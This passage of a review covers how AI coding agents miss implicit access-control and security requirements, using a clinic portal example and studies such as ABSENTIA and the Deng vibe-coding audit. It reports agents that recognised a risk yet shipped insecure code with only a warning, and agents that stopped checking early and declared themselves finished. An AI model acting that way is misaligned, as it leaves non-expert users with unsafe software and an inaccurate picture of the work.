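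The direction changes because a postcondition must guarantee at least as much as the list requires, while a precondition must not exclude inputs that the list allows. A solution succeeds only if its contract covers the whole list and its code verifies. Qian and colleagues compile their lists from the stated requirements, but the same method would work with obligations that experts inferred. If the clinic's list required refusing callers without permission, the clinic's first contract would fail, because "r = Results[id]" doesn't imply that anyone is refused.

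### The case for formalising intent

*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) argues that models should translate what users want into specifications that a computer can check, since people no longer review most of the code that models write. These specifications can range from a few tests to a full contract. For example, a request to "remove duplicates" from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 could mean keeping one 2 or removing both. A single example of the expected output settles which one the user meant, and the user doesn't have to read any code.

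There is some evidence that asking users about specific outputs helps them judge generated code. TiCoder, a system that Lahiri describes, generates several candidate programs, finds inputs for which their outputs differ, and asks the user which output is right. In a study with 15 professional developers, it raised the share of correct judgements from 40% to 84%. Generated postconditions can also be useful without being complete. In another experiment, they caught one in eight real bugs in a collection of Java projects.

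Lahiri's main reservation is that only the user can judge whether a specification is right, and people make mistakes when they do. Expert reviewers rated one generated contract as strong, although it had a serious gap. The function was supposed to return the elements that two lists share. The contract required every element of the result to be in both lists, but it didn't require every shared element to be in the result, so an empty list always satisfied it. An automated check found the gap by altering the outputs, which it could do because the correct outputs were already known.

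TiCoder could also miss the clinic's access check, because it asks the user about inputs on which its candidate programs disagree. If every candidate returned results to anyone who requested them, TiCoder would not ask whether access should be restricted. Adding more candidates would help only if at least one of them included the check.

Researchers at a 2025 seminar on formal specification also stressed human judgement and domain knowledge. The seminar's report, *Specification Engineering* by Chechik, Kang and colleagues, summarises a talk by Mauricio Castillo-Effen of Lockheed, who questioned whether written requirements contain the information that formalisation needs. In preliminary results from a design exercise on search-and-rescue drones, people drew on unstated knowledge of the context and reworked the problem before writing anything formal, while AI agents tended to commit to details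 too early and produced documents that only looked like specifications. One working group recommended that domain experts use models to help describe their field, but advised against encouraging non-experts to do so because they can't judge the output.

The clinic's manager can't read logic but is an expert in this sense. If someone thought to write a test in which one patient requests and receives another patient's result, the manager would immediately reject it.

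## Access control implied by a vague requirement

The requirement "Patients can view test results online and staff can update records" implies at least a dozen rules about who may do what to which data. For example, the clinic's manager would reject a system that let patients read each other's results. These rules, and the code that enforces them, are called access control.

### The rules behind the clinic's sentence

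A designer can derive the access rules by listing the roles, operations and records, then asking what a clinic would expect for each combination. The request mentions patients and staff, viewing and updating, and results and records. A designer who knows how clinics work would add that someone has to enter the results, someone has to open user accounts, and the system has to log who viewed what.

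| Who | Operation | Record | Rule | Why |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone not signed in | View | Any result | Refuse | The system can't protect confidentiality without knowing who is asking |
| Patient | View | Their own results | Allow | The request asks for this |
| Patient | View | Another patient's results | Refuse | Medical confidentiality |
| Patient | Change | Any result | Refuse | A result reports what a laboratory measured, and doctors rely on it |
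| Doctor or nurse | View and update | Records of patients they treat | Allow | The request lets staff update records, and treatment depends on them |
| Doctor or nurse | View | Records of other patients | Refuse, with exceptions the clinic must define | Confidentiality also binds staff who play no part in a patient's care |
| Receptionist | Update | Contact details | Client decides | "Staff" and "records" are both unclear |
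| Receptionist | View | Test results | Refuse unless the clinic gives a reason | Booking appointments doesn't require them |
| Laboratory | Add | Results of tests it ran | Allow | Patients can't view a result until somebody enters it |
| Laboratory | Correct | A released result | Allow, but keep the original | A doctor may already have acted on the first version |
| Administrator | Open accounts and assign roles | User accounts | Allow | Somebody has to decide who counts as staff |
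| Administrator | View | Test results | Refuse | Managing accounts doesn't require reading them |
| Anyone | Change or delete | Access log | Refuse | People could otherwise erase the evidence of what they did |

Most of the refusals follow from the security principle of least privilege, which is that people should get only the access their work requires. Applying this general principle takes domain knowledge, because the designer has to know what work a receptionist or a laboratory does.

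The clinic still has to decide whether a doctor on duty may open the record of an unconscious patient they have never treated, whether a doctor keeps access after a patient moves to another clinic, and whether a patient can let a carer read their results. Until it decides, refusing access is usually the safer provisional rule, because people complain when the system wrongly refuses them but may never notice when it wrongly lets someone in. The designer should ask about the unconscious patient first, because a mistaken refusal in an emergency could kill the patient.

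### Function-level and object-level authorisation

Signing in establishes who someone is, which is authentication. Deciding what that person may do is authorisation. Duarte, Oke and colleagues (2026), in *ABSENTIA*, write it as a relation, permitted(u, r), which holds if person u may act on record r. Adding the operation o splits it into two checks:

permitted(u, o, r) = mayPerform(role(u), o) and related(u, o, r)

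Function-level authorisation checks whether this kind of user may perform this kind of operation, for example whether patients may view results at all. Object-level authorisation then checks whether this user may act on this particular record. A patient who views their own result passes both checks, while one who tries to view a neighbour's passes the first and should fail the second.

The second check is easier to forget because the feature works without it in a demonstration. Suppose each patient at a clinic has one result, and the software checks only that the person asking is a patient. A demonstration with one test patient won't reveal the problem, because the only result that patient can open is their own. With 10,000 patients, the software allows 100 million combinations of patient and result, of which only 10,000 are correct. The mistake is also hard to notice on screen, since a patient's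 page normally links only to their own results.

Duarte and colleagues illustrate this with an accounting program. The code checks that the user has signed in, then fetches any invoice the user requests by number. The fix is one more check, that the invoice belongs to the user's account. But the original code would be correct in a program where all users share the invoices, so the fault can't be identified from the code alone.

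An object-level check also needs the right data. To restrict doctors to the patients they treat, the clinic's software must record who is treating whom. If a generated class diagram doesn't link doctors to their patients, a programmer who remembers the rule still can't enforce it without changing the design.

### The same application with and without a security section

Andročec (2026), in *Vibe Coding and Web Application Security*, tested how much of this a recent model supplies without being asked. Claude Opus 4.8, working in Claude Code, built six web applications twice each: a blog, a task manager, a file-upload service, a shop, a contact page that previews links, and an administrator's dashboard. The first prompt for each application described what it should do and didn't mention security. The second was the same prompt with a section of general security requirements added, identical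 for all six. The model got one attempt at each version, with no follow-up.

Andročec examined the 12 programs with automated scanners and by hand, and confirmed 75 flaws. The versions built without the security section had 51 and those built with it had 24. All 13 flaws rated critical or high were in the versions without it. These are the types of flaw across both sets:

| Type of flaw | Number |
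|---|---|
| Insecure configuration | 48 |
| Broken access control | 11 |
| Weak sign-in or session handling | 6 |
| Injection (input that the program mistakes for a command) | 4 |
| Weak or missing encryption | 3 |
| Insecure design | 2 |
| Fetching unsafe addresses on a user's behalf | 1 |

Many of the configuration flaws came from a setup file that Andročec kept the same in both versions, so they add equally to both totals. The paper doesn't break down the types of flaw by prompt, so we can't tell how many of the 11 access control flaws went away, but it lists missing access control among the causes of the difference between the totals. For instance, when the prompt had no security section, the contact application let people read an administrator's log without signing in. The other version fixed or reduced that problem.

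The model could evidently write these protections, since it did so once the prompt called for them. But the added section included explicit instructions to authorise each user's access to each resource, store passwords safely and keep secrets out of the code, so some of the improvement came from following stated requirements rather than inferring implicit ones. The model still had to work out which resources to protect, because the section didn't mention posts, tasks or orders.

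The study is small, and one person wrote the prompts and judged the flaws. If the section had made no difference and each pair were a coin toss, all six pairs would still favour it one time in 64. Andročec also cites an experiment in which a coding agent produced working solutions to 61% of 200 real programming tasks but secure ones to only 10.5%. Adding hints about the likely vulnerability, which were shorter than the section, barely helped.

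### Access control in published applications

Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, collected 9,041 open-source applications written almost entirely by Claude Code or Lovable, a platform that builds websites from descriptions. The median application had 8,254 lines of code and took about eight days from first change to last. The researchers drew a random sample of 200 from the 984 web applications that were live.

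AI auditors examined each application four times. Two of the researchers then reviewed the remaining reports by hand and kept a flaw only if both judged it exploitable. They confirmed 1,186 flaws, and 182 of the 200 applications (91%) had at least one.

Broken access control ranked first, with 339 flaws in 64% of the applications. About 79% of these flaws were critical or high severity, compared with 66% of all flaws. One affected application, a healthcare provider's platform, exposed a large amount of customer information.

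The researchers also traced how each flaw had arisen:

| Cause | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A security rule missing from the request | 658 | 55.5% |
| A design meant only for demonstration | 174 | 14.7% |
| A protection added in one place but not others | 110 | 9.3% |
| A bug fix that weakened security | 100 | 8.4% |
| A step the agent left to the user | 72 | 6.1% |
| A temporary shortcut that stayed in | 50 | 4.2% |
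| An invented technical detail | 13 | 1.1% |
| An insecure instruction from the user | 9 | 0.8% |

More than half of the flaws therefore look like missed implicit requirements. But Deng and colleagues worked from the code, its history and its comments, and seldom had the user's own words, so some users may have asked for something insecure in a chat that left no trace. The category also includes rules that apply to nearly all software, such as scrambling passwords before storing them, which require no knowledge of clinics or any other field.

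Even when an agent has thought of an access check, several of the other causes can lead it to leave the check out. In one application, the agent required a key for a new set of functions but left 11 older ones open. In another, it wrote a sign-in page that didn't check the password, with a comment saying this was temporary, and the application went live without the check.

### Rules the agent knew about

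Deng and colleagues attribute the missing rules to a "knowledge defect", in which the agent or the user fails to recognise what security requires. Their own follow-up experiment suggests that agents often have the knowledge. They picked 70 of the flaws, restored each project to its state before the flaw appeared, and asked an agent to build the same feature again. They tried eight setups, three times each, for 1,680 runs in all. The table shows how often the flaw came back:

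| Setup | Rules missing from the request | All 70 flaws |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra with a short prompt | 24.2% | 25.7% |
| Weaker model (GPT-5.6 Luna) | 40.9% | 39.5% |
| Stronger model (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 24.2% | 26.2% |
| Prompt asks for well-structured code | 24.2% | 22.9% |
| Prompt asks the agent to review its changes | 24.2% | 23.8% |
| Prompt asks for code ready for production | 6.1% | 11.0% |
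| Agent also has general security guidance | 9.1% | 11.9% |
| Detailed prompt with technical instructions | 36.4% | 45.7% |

A request for code that is "ready for production" names no security rule, but adding it reduced the number of runs with missing rules from 16 of 66 to 4. The model and the task were the same, so the model must already have learned most of those rules. This is better evidence of unused knowledge than the twin prompts, where the added section stated the rules. The result also agrees with the file-server experiment, in which chatbots fixed many of their programs once someone asked for secure code.

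Asking the agent to review its changes had no effect on these flaws, perhaps because it compared its code with the original request, which didn't contain the rule. The detailed technical prompt made things worse, possibly because agents followed the instructions more literally and used their own judgement less, which is how the researchers interpreted the agents' logs. A clinic that hires someone to write a long, precise prompt could get a system that exposes more data than one built from a single sentence, unless the prompt includes the access rules.

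The figures for missing rules come from only 22 flaws, all of which an agent had already produced once, so they don't measure how often agents miss rules in general.

In 90 of the 434 runs where a flaw came back, the agent explicitly recognised the risk and delivered the insecure code anyway, often with a warning, comment or recommendation instead of a fix. The true share may be higher, because an agent could recognise a risk without writing it down. A comment such as "restrict access before launch" would help a professional developer, but the clinic's manager will probably never open the code.

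### Moltbook, Lovable and Grok Build

A data leak in a vibe-coded application can come from the model's code, an unsafe platform default, or a user publishing something private.

The Lovable case concerns row-level security, which is a set of database rules that decide who may read or change each row. If a website lets visitors' browsers query the database directly, these rules provide the object-level authorisation. Deng and colleagues cite an official vulnerability record from 2025, rated 9.3 out of 10 for severity, which describes Lovable-generated sites whose rules were insufficient. People who hadn't signed in could access users' data. This was a failure of the generated software, because the site would have leaked data even if its user had chosen every sharing setting correctly.

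Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had a similar gap when it opened in January 2026. Its founder, Matt Schlicht, said AI had written all of its code. The security company Wiz found that the database lacked row-level rules, so outsiders could read and change its contents. These included private messages, about 1.5 million agents' access tokens and 35,000 email addresses. Moltbook closed the gap within hours of hearing from Wiz. The AI that wrote the code probably left the rules out, but Schlicht also launched the site without anyone noticing they were missing.

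Counts of public applications are weaker evidence about models. The security company Red Access found about 380,000 publicly accessible pages, applications and files made with Lovable, Base44, Replit and Netlify. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) reported that about 5,000 contained sensitive corporate data. The Hacker News' later *What 2,000 Exposed Vibe-Coded Apps Reveal About the Limits of Most Security* (2026) reported that 5,000 looked corporate and more than 2,000 of those contained sensitive data. Even those are hard to confirm. According to PPC Land's *vibe coded apps are exposing corporate and personal data to the open*, Wix, which owns Base44, complained that Red Access had provided no examples. Red Access disputed this and said that owners had confirmed exposures in a few dozen cases.

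Grok Build shows all three kinds of failure. It turns a description typed into the Grok chatbot into a working application, and xAI announced it for every subscription plan in August 2026 (*Grok Build on web and mobile*, 2026). In November, the security company Claroc reported that it had found 37,571 live Grok applications and that 35,578 of them opened without a sign-in. The Hacker News' *Over 35,000 Grok-Built Apps Exposed Online, Some Leaking Confidential Data and Passwords* (2026) describes some of the contents, including a hospital group's directory of more than 3,500 employees and a briefing on a patient in intensive care.

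Most of the open applications were games, calculators and landing pages, which are supposed to be public. Claroc estimated that about 10% held internal or personal data and that about 2%, or roughly 700 applications, held something serious.

The platform's default probably explains many of these exposures. In Claroc's paid account, the publishing screen had "Anyone with the link" preselected. The links weren't secret either, because public records of internet addresses can reveal them. ChatGPT's application builder defaulted to "Only me" when Claroc tried it.

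Users were also partly responsible, since nothing became public until they chose to publish it. *Researchers found 35,578 Grok-built apps open to strangers* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that SpaceXSI, formerly xAI, made this point in its defence and added that its employees' accounts default to "Only you". Yet 24 of the open applications belonged to staff at SpaceXSI and its sister company X. If SpaceXSI's staff had that default when they published, some of them must have changed it.

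To find out what Grok would protect on its own, Claroc had it build two applications with made-up data and left the default setting in place. The first, a contact list, had no sign-in, and a visitor could add entries. The second was a customer list for a sales team of four. Grok added a sign-in page without being asked, along with a check that the person belonged to the team. But the code made everyone who signed in a team member before it ran the check, so everyone passed. An uninvited person with a Google account could read, change and delete customer records.

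Here the model recognised that only the team should see the list and wrote a rule to that effect, but the rule never refused anyone. The hosting company Cyberdine Systems' *Grok Build* argues that the AI mostly did nothing wrong and that neither it nor the user asked who should see the application. That is fair for a calculator whose sharing was set carelessly, but not for the customer list. Two test applications are too few to show how often Grok makes such mistakes, but they do show that a private sharing setting and correct authorisation are separate protections. The "Invited users" setting would have kept strangers away from the customer list, but it wouldn't stop one of the clinic's invited patients from reading another's results.

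### Why scanners miss an absent check

Developers run automated scanners to catch security flaws before release, but they are much better at finding dangerous code than at detecting a missing rule. Duarte and colleagues compare access control with injection. In an injection flaw, text from a user reaches a sensitive operation, such as a database query, in a form that can change what the operation does. Someone can define that pattern once for a programming language and search for it in any program written in that language.

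No standard code pattern identifies a missing ownership check, because ownership rules differ between applications. One line of code also isn't enough to tell that the check is missing, since a query that fetches a result by number is safe if another part of the program has already confirmed that the result belongs to the user. A scanner that can't detect that earlier check must either flag every such query or ignore them all.

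To measure the problem, the researchers collected 30 access control flaws that maintainers of 25 open-source projects had disclosed and fixed since 2025. In half of them, the software failed to check whether the user was allowed to access a particular record. In another ten, an operation had no permission check. CodeQL and Semgrep, two widely used scanners, found none of the 30, although Semgrep produced 6,398 warnings about other issues.

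Their own system, ABSENTIA, uses language models to work out the missing rules from the code. It first lists the application's routes (the addresses where the application accepts requests) and the code behind each. An agent then goes through the routes one at a time and writes down what each should guarantee, such as "an invoice goes only to the account that owns it". It looks for the code that enforces each guarantee and reports a flaw if it can describe a request that would break the guarantee but that the code would accept.

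| Method, all using the same model | Flaws found, of 30 | Reports per application | Reports confirmed by an AI verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent searches freely | 3 | 6 | 73.6% |
| Agent examines each route | 18 | 119 | 40.5% |
| Agent examines each route and states its guarantees (ABSENTIA) | 19 | 77 | 50.8% |

Nearly all of the improvement came from making the agent look at every route. When not made to do this, it used an average of 59 of its 200 permitted steps and usually declared itself finished. The agents in the simulated phone scenarios and freelance jobs also stopped looking or asking too early. As in those cases, the model here could do much more than it did unprompted.

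ABSENTIA still requires a lot of human work. A security reviewer who checked a sample of its reports confirmed only 42%, and for two of the 19 flaws it found, it kept reporting the flaw after the maintainers had fixed it. For eight of the 11 flaws it missed, an agent had examined the right route but failed to detect the problem. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5, found 22 of the 27 flaws whose routes ABSENTIA had listed, compared with 19 for the original model.

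ABSENTIA infers the rules from the application's code, so the code has to contain some hint of them. In the clinic's software, a patient number stored with each result suggests that the result belongs to that patient. But if the software doesn't record which doctor treats whom, little in it would suggest that doctors should see only their own patients' results. The agent would have to know this about clinics already, as the agent that wrote the software should have.

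Ordinary tests and AI reviewers can also fail to notice a missing protection. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (Bai, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) examined 170 cases in which agents' security work passed its functional checks but remained insecure. In 48.2% of them, the agent left out a necessary protection. Some of the systems included an AI reviewer, which didn't catch these flaws either. All the systems ran on GPT-4o mini, an old and small model, so newer reviewers may do better.

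### Comparison with human-written software

People forget access checks too. In November 2025, a missing access check in OpenReview, the website that many AI conferences use for peer review, exposed the identities of authors and reviewers for more than 10,000 submissions. Duarte and colleagues report that some of those who obtained the data harassed reviewers or offered them bribes.

It is much harder to tell whether models forget more often. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, found broken access control in 3.74% of the applications in its data, while Deng and colleagues found it in 64% of theirs. They report both figures but warn against comparing them directly, because the applications and the methods of finding flaws were so different. Their audit combined four AI reviews with manual checks. A survey using ordinary scanners would miss most such flaws whoever had written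 the code, so a large part of the gap could come from how thoroughly people looked.

Controlled studies have compared people with and without AI help, but they mostly used early assistants and didn't test access control in particular. Andročec summarises three from 2023. In one, developers with an assistant wrote less secure code while believing it was more secure. Another found only a small effect on security. The third found that GitHub Copilot repeated a known human mistake in about a third of cases, but wasn't consistently worse than the programmers who had made those mistakes.

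Some of the difference may arise after the code is written. Deng and colleagues point out that professional teams also forget plans and write temporary shortcuts, but they have requirement checks, code reviews and release procedures to catch these problems. A clinic manager who builds a portal in a week usually has none of these, so an access check that the model leaves out will probably still be missing when patients start using the portal.

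## Writing the obligations down and detecting missing ones

A clinic manager who has nobody to review a model's code can still try to get the requirements right before the model writes it. The manager can write down every obligation or use software to look for missing ones. In the twin-prompt study, a security section written by a researcher eliminated the most serious flaws, but the manager would have to write a similar one alone.

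### Three levels of specification

Onagh and Nayebi (2026), in *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code*, had 72 people write a small Python program with the free version of ChatGPT-4o. All had taken a course in requirements engineering. Half wrote a function that suggests meeting times, and half wrote one that checks whether a set of requests fits the available resources. The short task descriptions left a lot open. For example, one required meetings to fall within "typical working hours" without defining them.

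The researchers randomly divided the participants into three groups of 24, balanced for Python skill and experience with language models. The first group went straight to ChatGPT. The second first filled in a short template with the goal, inputs, outputs, acceptance criteria, constraints and assumptions. The third filled in a fuller template that also asked for invariants, negative requirements (things the program must not do), edge cases and rules for breaking ties. Everyone wrote at least five tests and confirmed that their code passed them. Onagh and Nayebi then ran 33 hidden tests on each program:

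| | No template | Short template | Full template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests failed, of 33 | 21.54 | 19.67 | 11.38 |
| Fully correct programs, of 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Failure rate, invariants | 92.71% | 85.42% | 31.46% |
| Failure rate, omitted constraints | 76.49% | 71.06% | 51.36% |
| Failure rate, unsupported assumptions | 58.33% | 49.54% | 23.61% |
| Failure rate, edge cases | 48.15% | 47.92% | 31.02% |
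| Failure rate, tie-breaking | 8.33% | 0% | 0% |

The short template reduced failures by only 8.7%, while the full one reduced them by 47.2%. Organising the request evidently helped much less than thinking about rules that the request didn't contain. With the full template, the average program still failed about a third of the tests.

The study's design probably favoured the full template. Onagh and Nayebi based the hidden tests on the task descriptions and "plausible domain rules", and the kinds of failure they tested for closely match the template's headings, so filling in the template prompted participants to think about what the tests would check. Some of the rules may also have been choices for a client to make, and the participants had no client to ask.

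The effect is less certain than the averages suggest. A simple comparison of the three groups gave p < 0.001, but an analysis that adjusted for the task gave weaker evidence. It estimated that the full-template group had 0.48 times as many failures as the group with no template (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.93), with a p-value of 0.029. Correcting for multiple comparisons raised that to 0.205, well above the usual threshold of 0.05. The tasks were also small, and ChatGPT-4o is an old model that may have needed more help than current ones.

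Filling in the template also made people spend time thinking about the problem, and that alone could have helped. The number and length of their prompts did not explain the difference between the groups.

### Which headings helped

Onagh and Nayebi also looked at which parts of a specification went with success. They used the odds ratio

OR = [p₁ / (1 − p₁)] / [p₀ / (1 − p₀)]

where p₁ is the share of hidden tests passed when a specification contained a certain element and p₀ the share when it didn't. The ratio was 2.80 for functional requirements, 2.62 for both invariants and negative requirements, 1.99 for tie-breaking rules and 1.48 for exception handling. For acceptance criteria it was only 0.37.

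This doesn't mean that acceptance criteria do harm. Onagh and Nayebi suggest that the criteria appeared more often in harder specifications. A simpler explanation is that, in the templates as printed, only the short template called for acceptance criteria and only the full one called for invariants and negative requirements, so the ratios may mostly reflect the difference between the two groups. Invariants and negative requirements have the same confidence interval, presumably because the same people wrote both. The clinic's confidentiality rule could be written as either an invariant or a negative requirement, and the experiment can't show which would work better.

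The participants also predicted their pass rates on the hidden tests. Those with no template overestimated by 22.78 percentage points, while those with the full template underestimated by 22.20 points. The short-template group came closest, overestimating by 5.65 points. The full-template group's error was almost as large as the no-template group's, although Onagh and Nayebi describe its predictions as better calibrated. Underestimating is still the safer mistake, because a developer who doubts the code is more likely to keep testing it.

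Finally, everyone had to add a new rule, such as no meetings starting after 15:00 on Fridays. Only eight of the 72 programs then failed a test they had passed before, too few to show whether a fuller specification makes later changes safer.

### Giving security requirements to a coding agent

Many security requirements apply to a wide range of software, so a developer can reuse an existing list. Farinha (2026) tested this in *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution*, using a security manual and a server that supplies parts of it to coding agents. The server matches words in the task to areas such as input validation, filters the manual's requirements by risk level, and returns those that seem relevant, but no code. Farinha calls the requirements "governed" because each comes with an identifier, a version, a source and the risk levels at which it applies.

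The first benchmark, DualGauge, tested Claude Code running Opus 4.7 on 59 Python tasks, and another language model judged most of the test results. The second, BaxBench, tested Claude Opus 4.5 by running real exploits against the 28 web applications it was asked to write.

| | Without the requirements | With the requirements |
|---|---|---|
| DualGauge: passed all security tests | 44.1% | 78.0% |
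| DualGauge: passed all functional tests | 42.4% | 33.9% |
| DualGauge: passed both | 20.3% | 30.5% |
| BaxBench: passed all functional tests | 26 of 28 | 21 of 28 |
| BaxBench: functional, and no exploit worked | 17 of 28 | 18 of 28 |

Security clearly improved on DualGauge. On BaxBench, the share of working applications that resisted every exploit rose from 65% to 86%, mostly because fewer applications worked. The number that were both functional and secure rose by only one. Farinha had chosen this combined measure in advance as the main one for DualGauge, and it didn't improve significantly on either benchmark.

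Some of the functional failures came from code that was stricter than the tests allowed. One BaxBench application rejected the test password "pass1" because it was shorter than eight characters. Another would not start with the 11-character secret key the benchmark supplied. A login service rejected valid users because the test's requests included a name field that the specification hadn't listed. Experts would expect some minimum password length, so these failures don't all count against the code. But the exact minimum is a choice, and rejecting an extra field can break a system that other software already relies on.

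Of the 23 DualGauge tasks that became secure, 17 failed at least one functional test. Farinha attributes seven of these failures to a conflict between a security requirement and the test. Farinha, who also wrote the manual, made that judgement alone after seeing the results. The DualGauge judge wasn't fully reliable either, since it marked every security test as passed for two programs that hadn't run.

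BaxBench also has a prompt that lists the weaknesses its tests check, a list a real developer wouldn't have. With that prompt, 23 of the 28 applications were functional and secure. A much shorter prompt may work nearly as well. In BaxBench's published results for Opus 4.5, which cover more languages and frameworks, telling the model to follow security best practices raised the share of functional and secure applications from 56% to 66%, while the list raised it to 69%. Farinha didn't test that short reminder, so we don't know whether the manual improves on it. The published result is consistent with the experiment in which asking for production-ready code restored many missing protections.

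### Security obligations in hardware code

The same problem is more serious for chips, because nobody can patch a circuit after manufacture. In *Unsaid, Unsafe?*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied models that write code describing circuits. Engineers often record security obligations separately from the description of what a circuit does. In OpenTitan, an open-source design for a security chip, separate configuration files list 283 countermeasures. A model that receives only the functional description may therefore see few of them.

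Yang and colleagues define this kind of gap formally. Let s be a specification, w a known type of weakness, and O_w the set of obligations a design must satisfy to avoid it. The specification is security-incomplete with respect to w if

∃ o ∈ O_w such that content(s) ⊭ o

A specification is incomplete when at least one of the obligations doesn't follow from what it states. For example, a circuit that encrypts data with a secret key should erase the key when it finishes or hits an error, and should never expose what is left of the key on an output. The encryption works without these protections, so functional tests won't reveal that they are missing. A specification can also satisfy an obligation without mentioning security. If it requires the memory that holds the key to read as zero after each use, the circuit has to erase the key.

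By this definition, the clinic's request is security-incomplete with respect to unauthorised access, because "patients can view test results online" doesn't entail that the system refuses other patients access to those results. But applying the definition requires O_w, which the request doesn't supply. Yang and colleagues derive their obligations from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of flaws that they acknowledge isn't exhaustive.

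They took 98 designs from real chip projects, removed the security obligations from the specifications, and had five models write each design in four languages, with their reasoning modes turned off. These are the average pass rates:

| What the model received or did | Functional tests | Security tests | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional specification only | 76.3% | 23.3% | 19.0% |
| Wrote its own security analysis first | 63.4% | 54.2% | 45.6% |
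| Received the name and description of the relevant weakness | 60.1% | 59.4% | 50.2% |
| Used the RTL-Obliger system | 71.9% | 69.5% | 61.6% |

Naming the weakness raised the security pass rate by 36 points, and the models' own analysis alone raised it by 31. The models could already avoid many of the flaws but hadn't done so when given only the functional specification. As in Farinha's experiments, more attention to security came with more functional failures.

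Yang and colleagues built RTL-Obliger to reduce this burden. A language model turns the specification into a structured list of what the circuit stores, what happens to it and when. An ordinary program then compares the list with patterns based on the CWE. If a reusable register holds a secret key and nothing clears it at the end, the program reports that register by name. A language model discards the obligations that don't apply, writes a working draft of the circuit without the remaining ones, and then revises the draft to meet them.

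The pattern check mattered most. When the researchers had one model propose the obligations itself, the share of designs that passed both kinds of test fell from 57.8% to 49.7%. But they wrote the patterns for the same five families of weakness that the security tests cover, so the patterns gave RTL-Obliger much of the knowledge it needed. It still failed 3,765 of 9,800 attempts. In 73.2% of those failures, the model had received obligations for the final revision and still produced code that failed a test.

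### Finding hidden assumptions in a sentence

Detection tools start from a requirement that someone has already written. HiddenLens, by Singh and colleagues, has six layers, which their hospital example illustrates with the sentence "Doctors can view and update patient records quickly":

1. An older language model called BERT scores how unclear each word is. The score is H(w) = −Σ αᵢⱼ log αᵢⱼ, where αᵢⱼ is the average attention that part j of layer i gives to the word. A high score means that this attention is spread evenly, which Singh and colleagues treat as a sign of vagueness. Up to four words move on, provided they score above 60% of the highest score in the sentence. "Quickly" is one.
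2. A larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, states the assumption behind each word, the risk if it is wrong, and a question for the analyst.
3. A second BERT model sorts the assumption into performance, security, scalability, usability, reliability or domain.
4. Llama suggests three to five answers, such as a limit of 200 milliseconds.
5. The analyst chooses an answer, writes another, or asks for a simpler version of the question.
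6. A program replaces the unclear word with the chosen answer.

HiddenLens had a precision of 0.81 and a recall of 0.78, for an F1 score of 0.79, compared with 0.46 for a list of vague keywords and 0.62 for a language model with a plain prompt. The BERT scores in the first layer added only about 0.03 to the F1 score. Most of the improvement came from giving Llama worked examples with step-by-step reasoning.

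These scores are hard to interpret. The paper describes its 312 requirements and 847 assumptions as manually annotated, but in its stated procedure a language model writes the annotations. The F1 score may therefore partly measure how well one model agrees with another. In addition, a detected assumption counted as correct if its wording overlapped enough with an annotation, even if the two meant different things.

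A more basic limitation is that the first layer's highest-scoring word always passes the cut-off, even in a sentence with nothing wrong, because the cut-off is set relative to that word's score. "Patients can view test results online" also contains no vague term like "securely" to flag. Llama might still connect "results" with confidentiality, but the last layer can only replace words, which makes it awkward to add a rule.

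In the hospital example, the original text said that data must be "stored securely" and open only to "authorized personnel", and HiddenLens expanded this into encryption, access by role and a log. Access by role is only function-level authorisation, so the new requirement doesn't specify which patients' records each doctor may open. Replacing words can also garble the text. One rewritten sentence has nurses giving medicine "within 2 minutes of electronic order receipt medication".

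### Recovering requirements that researchers removed

Researchers can measure how many missing requirements a tool finds by deleting some from a finished document and checking whether the tool suggests them. Kassab and AbdElhameed (2025) did this in *Detecting and Repairing Incomplete Software Requirements with Multi-LLM Ensembles*, removing high- and medium-priority requirements from documents for a methane monitor, a smart home, a patient monitor and an Antarctic research station.

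Their tool has language models draft a domain model of the system. The models then look for concepts that no requirement covers and for features that such a system would normally have. They also check that each requirement names who does what to which object. When several models work together, the tool combines their suggestions by voting or has one model merge them. The table shows the average share of removed requirements that the main configurations recovered:

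| Configuration | Recall |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat alone | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o mini alone | 46.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 alone | 52.5% |
| All three, weighted vote | 44.8% |
| All three, majority vote | 61.3% |
| All three, merged by Claude | 75.2% |
| All three, merged by GPT-4o mini | 80.6% |

Kassab and AbdElhameed summarise this as 0 to 52% for single models and over 75% for the ensemble. The single-model range runs from the worst result on one document to the best average. On the methane monitor, GPT-4o mini and Claude each recovered every missing requirement alone. The ensemble averaged over 75% only when one model merged the results of all three, although the pair of Claude and GPT-4o mini also reached 78.6%.

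Merging helps because the models miss different things. If their misses were independent, the chance that at least one of the three finds a given omission would be

1 − (1 − 0.525)(1 − 0.463)(1 − 0.186) ≈ 0.79

which is close to the best result. (The estimate is rough, since each model's recall varied widely between documents.) Voting works less well because it can throw out an omission that only one model noticed.

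The test is easier than the clinic's problem because the rest of each document was still there, including an overview and related requirements that contained clues to what was missing. The clinic has only a single sentence, and nobody ever wrote the missing rules down.

The tool also made suggestions that matched none of the removed requirements. In every configuration, the two researchers judged at least 95% of these plausible on average. Their criteria included whether a suggestion fit what people commonly expect in the domain, so a suggestion could be plausible without being necessary. For instance, an announcement feature for a smart home might count as plausible even if the client had no use for it.

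### Why omissions are hard to review

*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that models are much better at judging whether an item belongs in a set than at listing the whole set. In one task, a model had to pick out every word with a double letter from a list. In review tests, the researchers added wrong items or left out correct ones, and models caught the additions six to seven times as often as the omissions. A reviewer can question an extra item because it is on the page, but has to work out the complete list to find a missing one.

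Most of these experiments gave models no time to reason. When GPT-5.1 could reason first, the gap between judging and listing almost disappeared on tasks with a simple rule. Reasoning didn't reliably help models write tests for a program from a description, a task with no simple rule. The clinic's request is more like writing those tests.

This suggests splitting the search for omissions into separate judgements. ABSENTIA found far more missing access checks when it had to examine every route, and a grid can prompt the same item-by-item check of requirements. *Unlocking the Silent Needs* describes ReqCompleter, which builds a grid of the create, read, update and delete operations for each kind of data in a system. An empty cell may mean a missing function. In the clinic's grid, the request fills "read" for test results but leaves "create" empty, so ReqCompleter could detect that somebody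 has to enter them.

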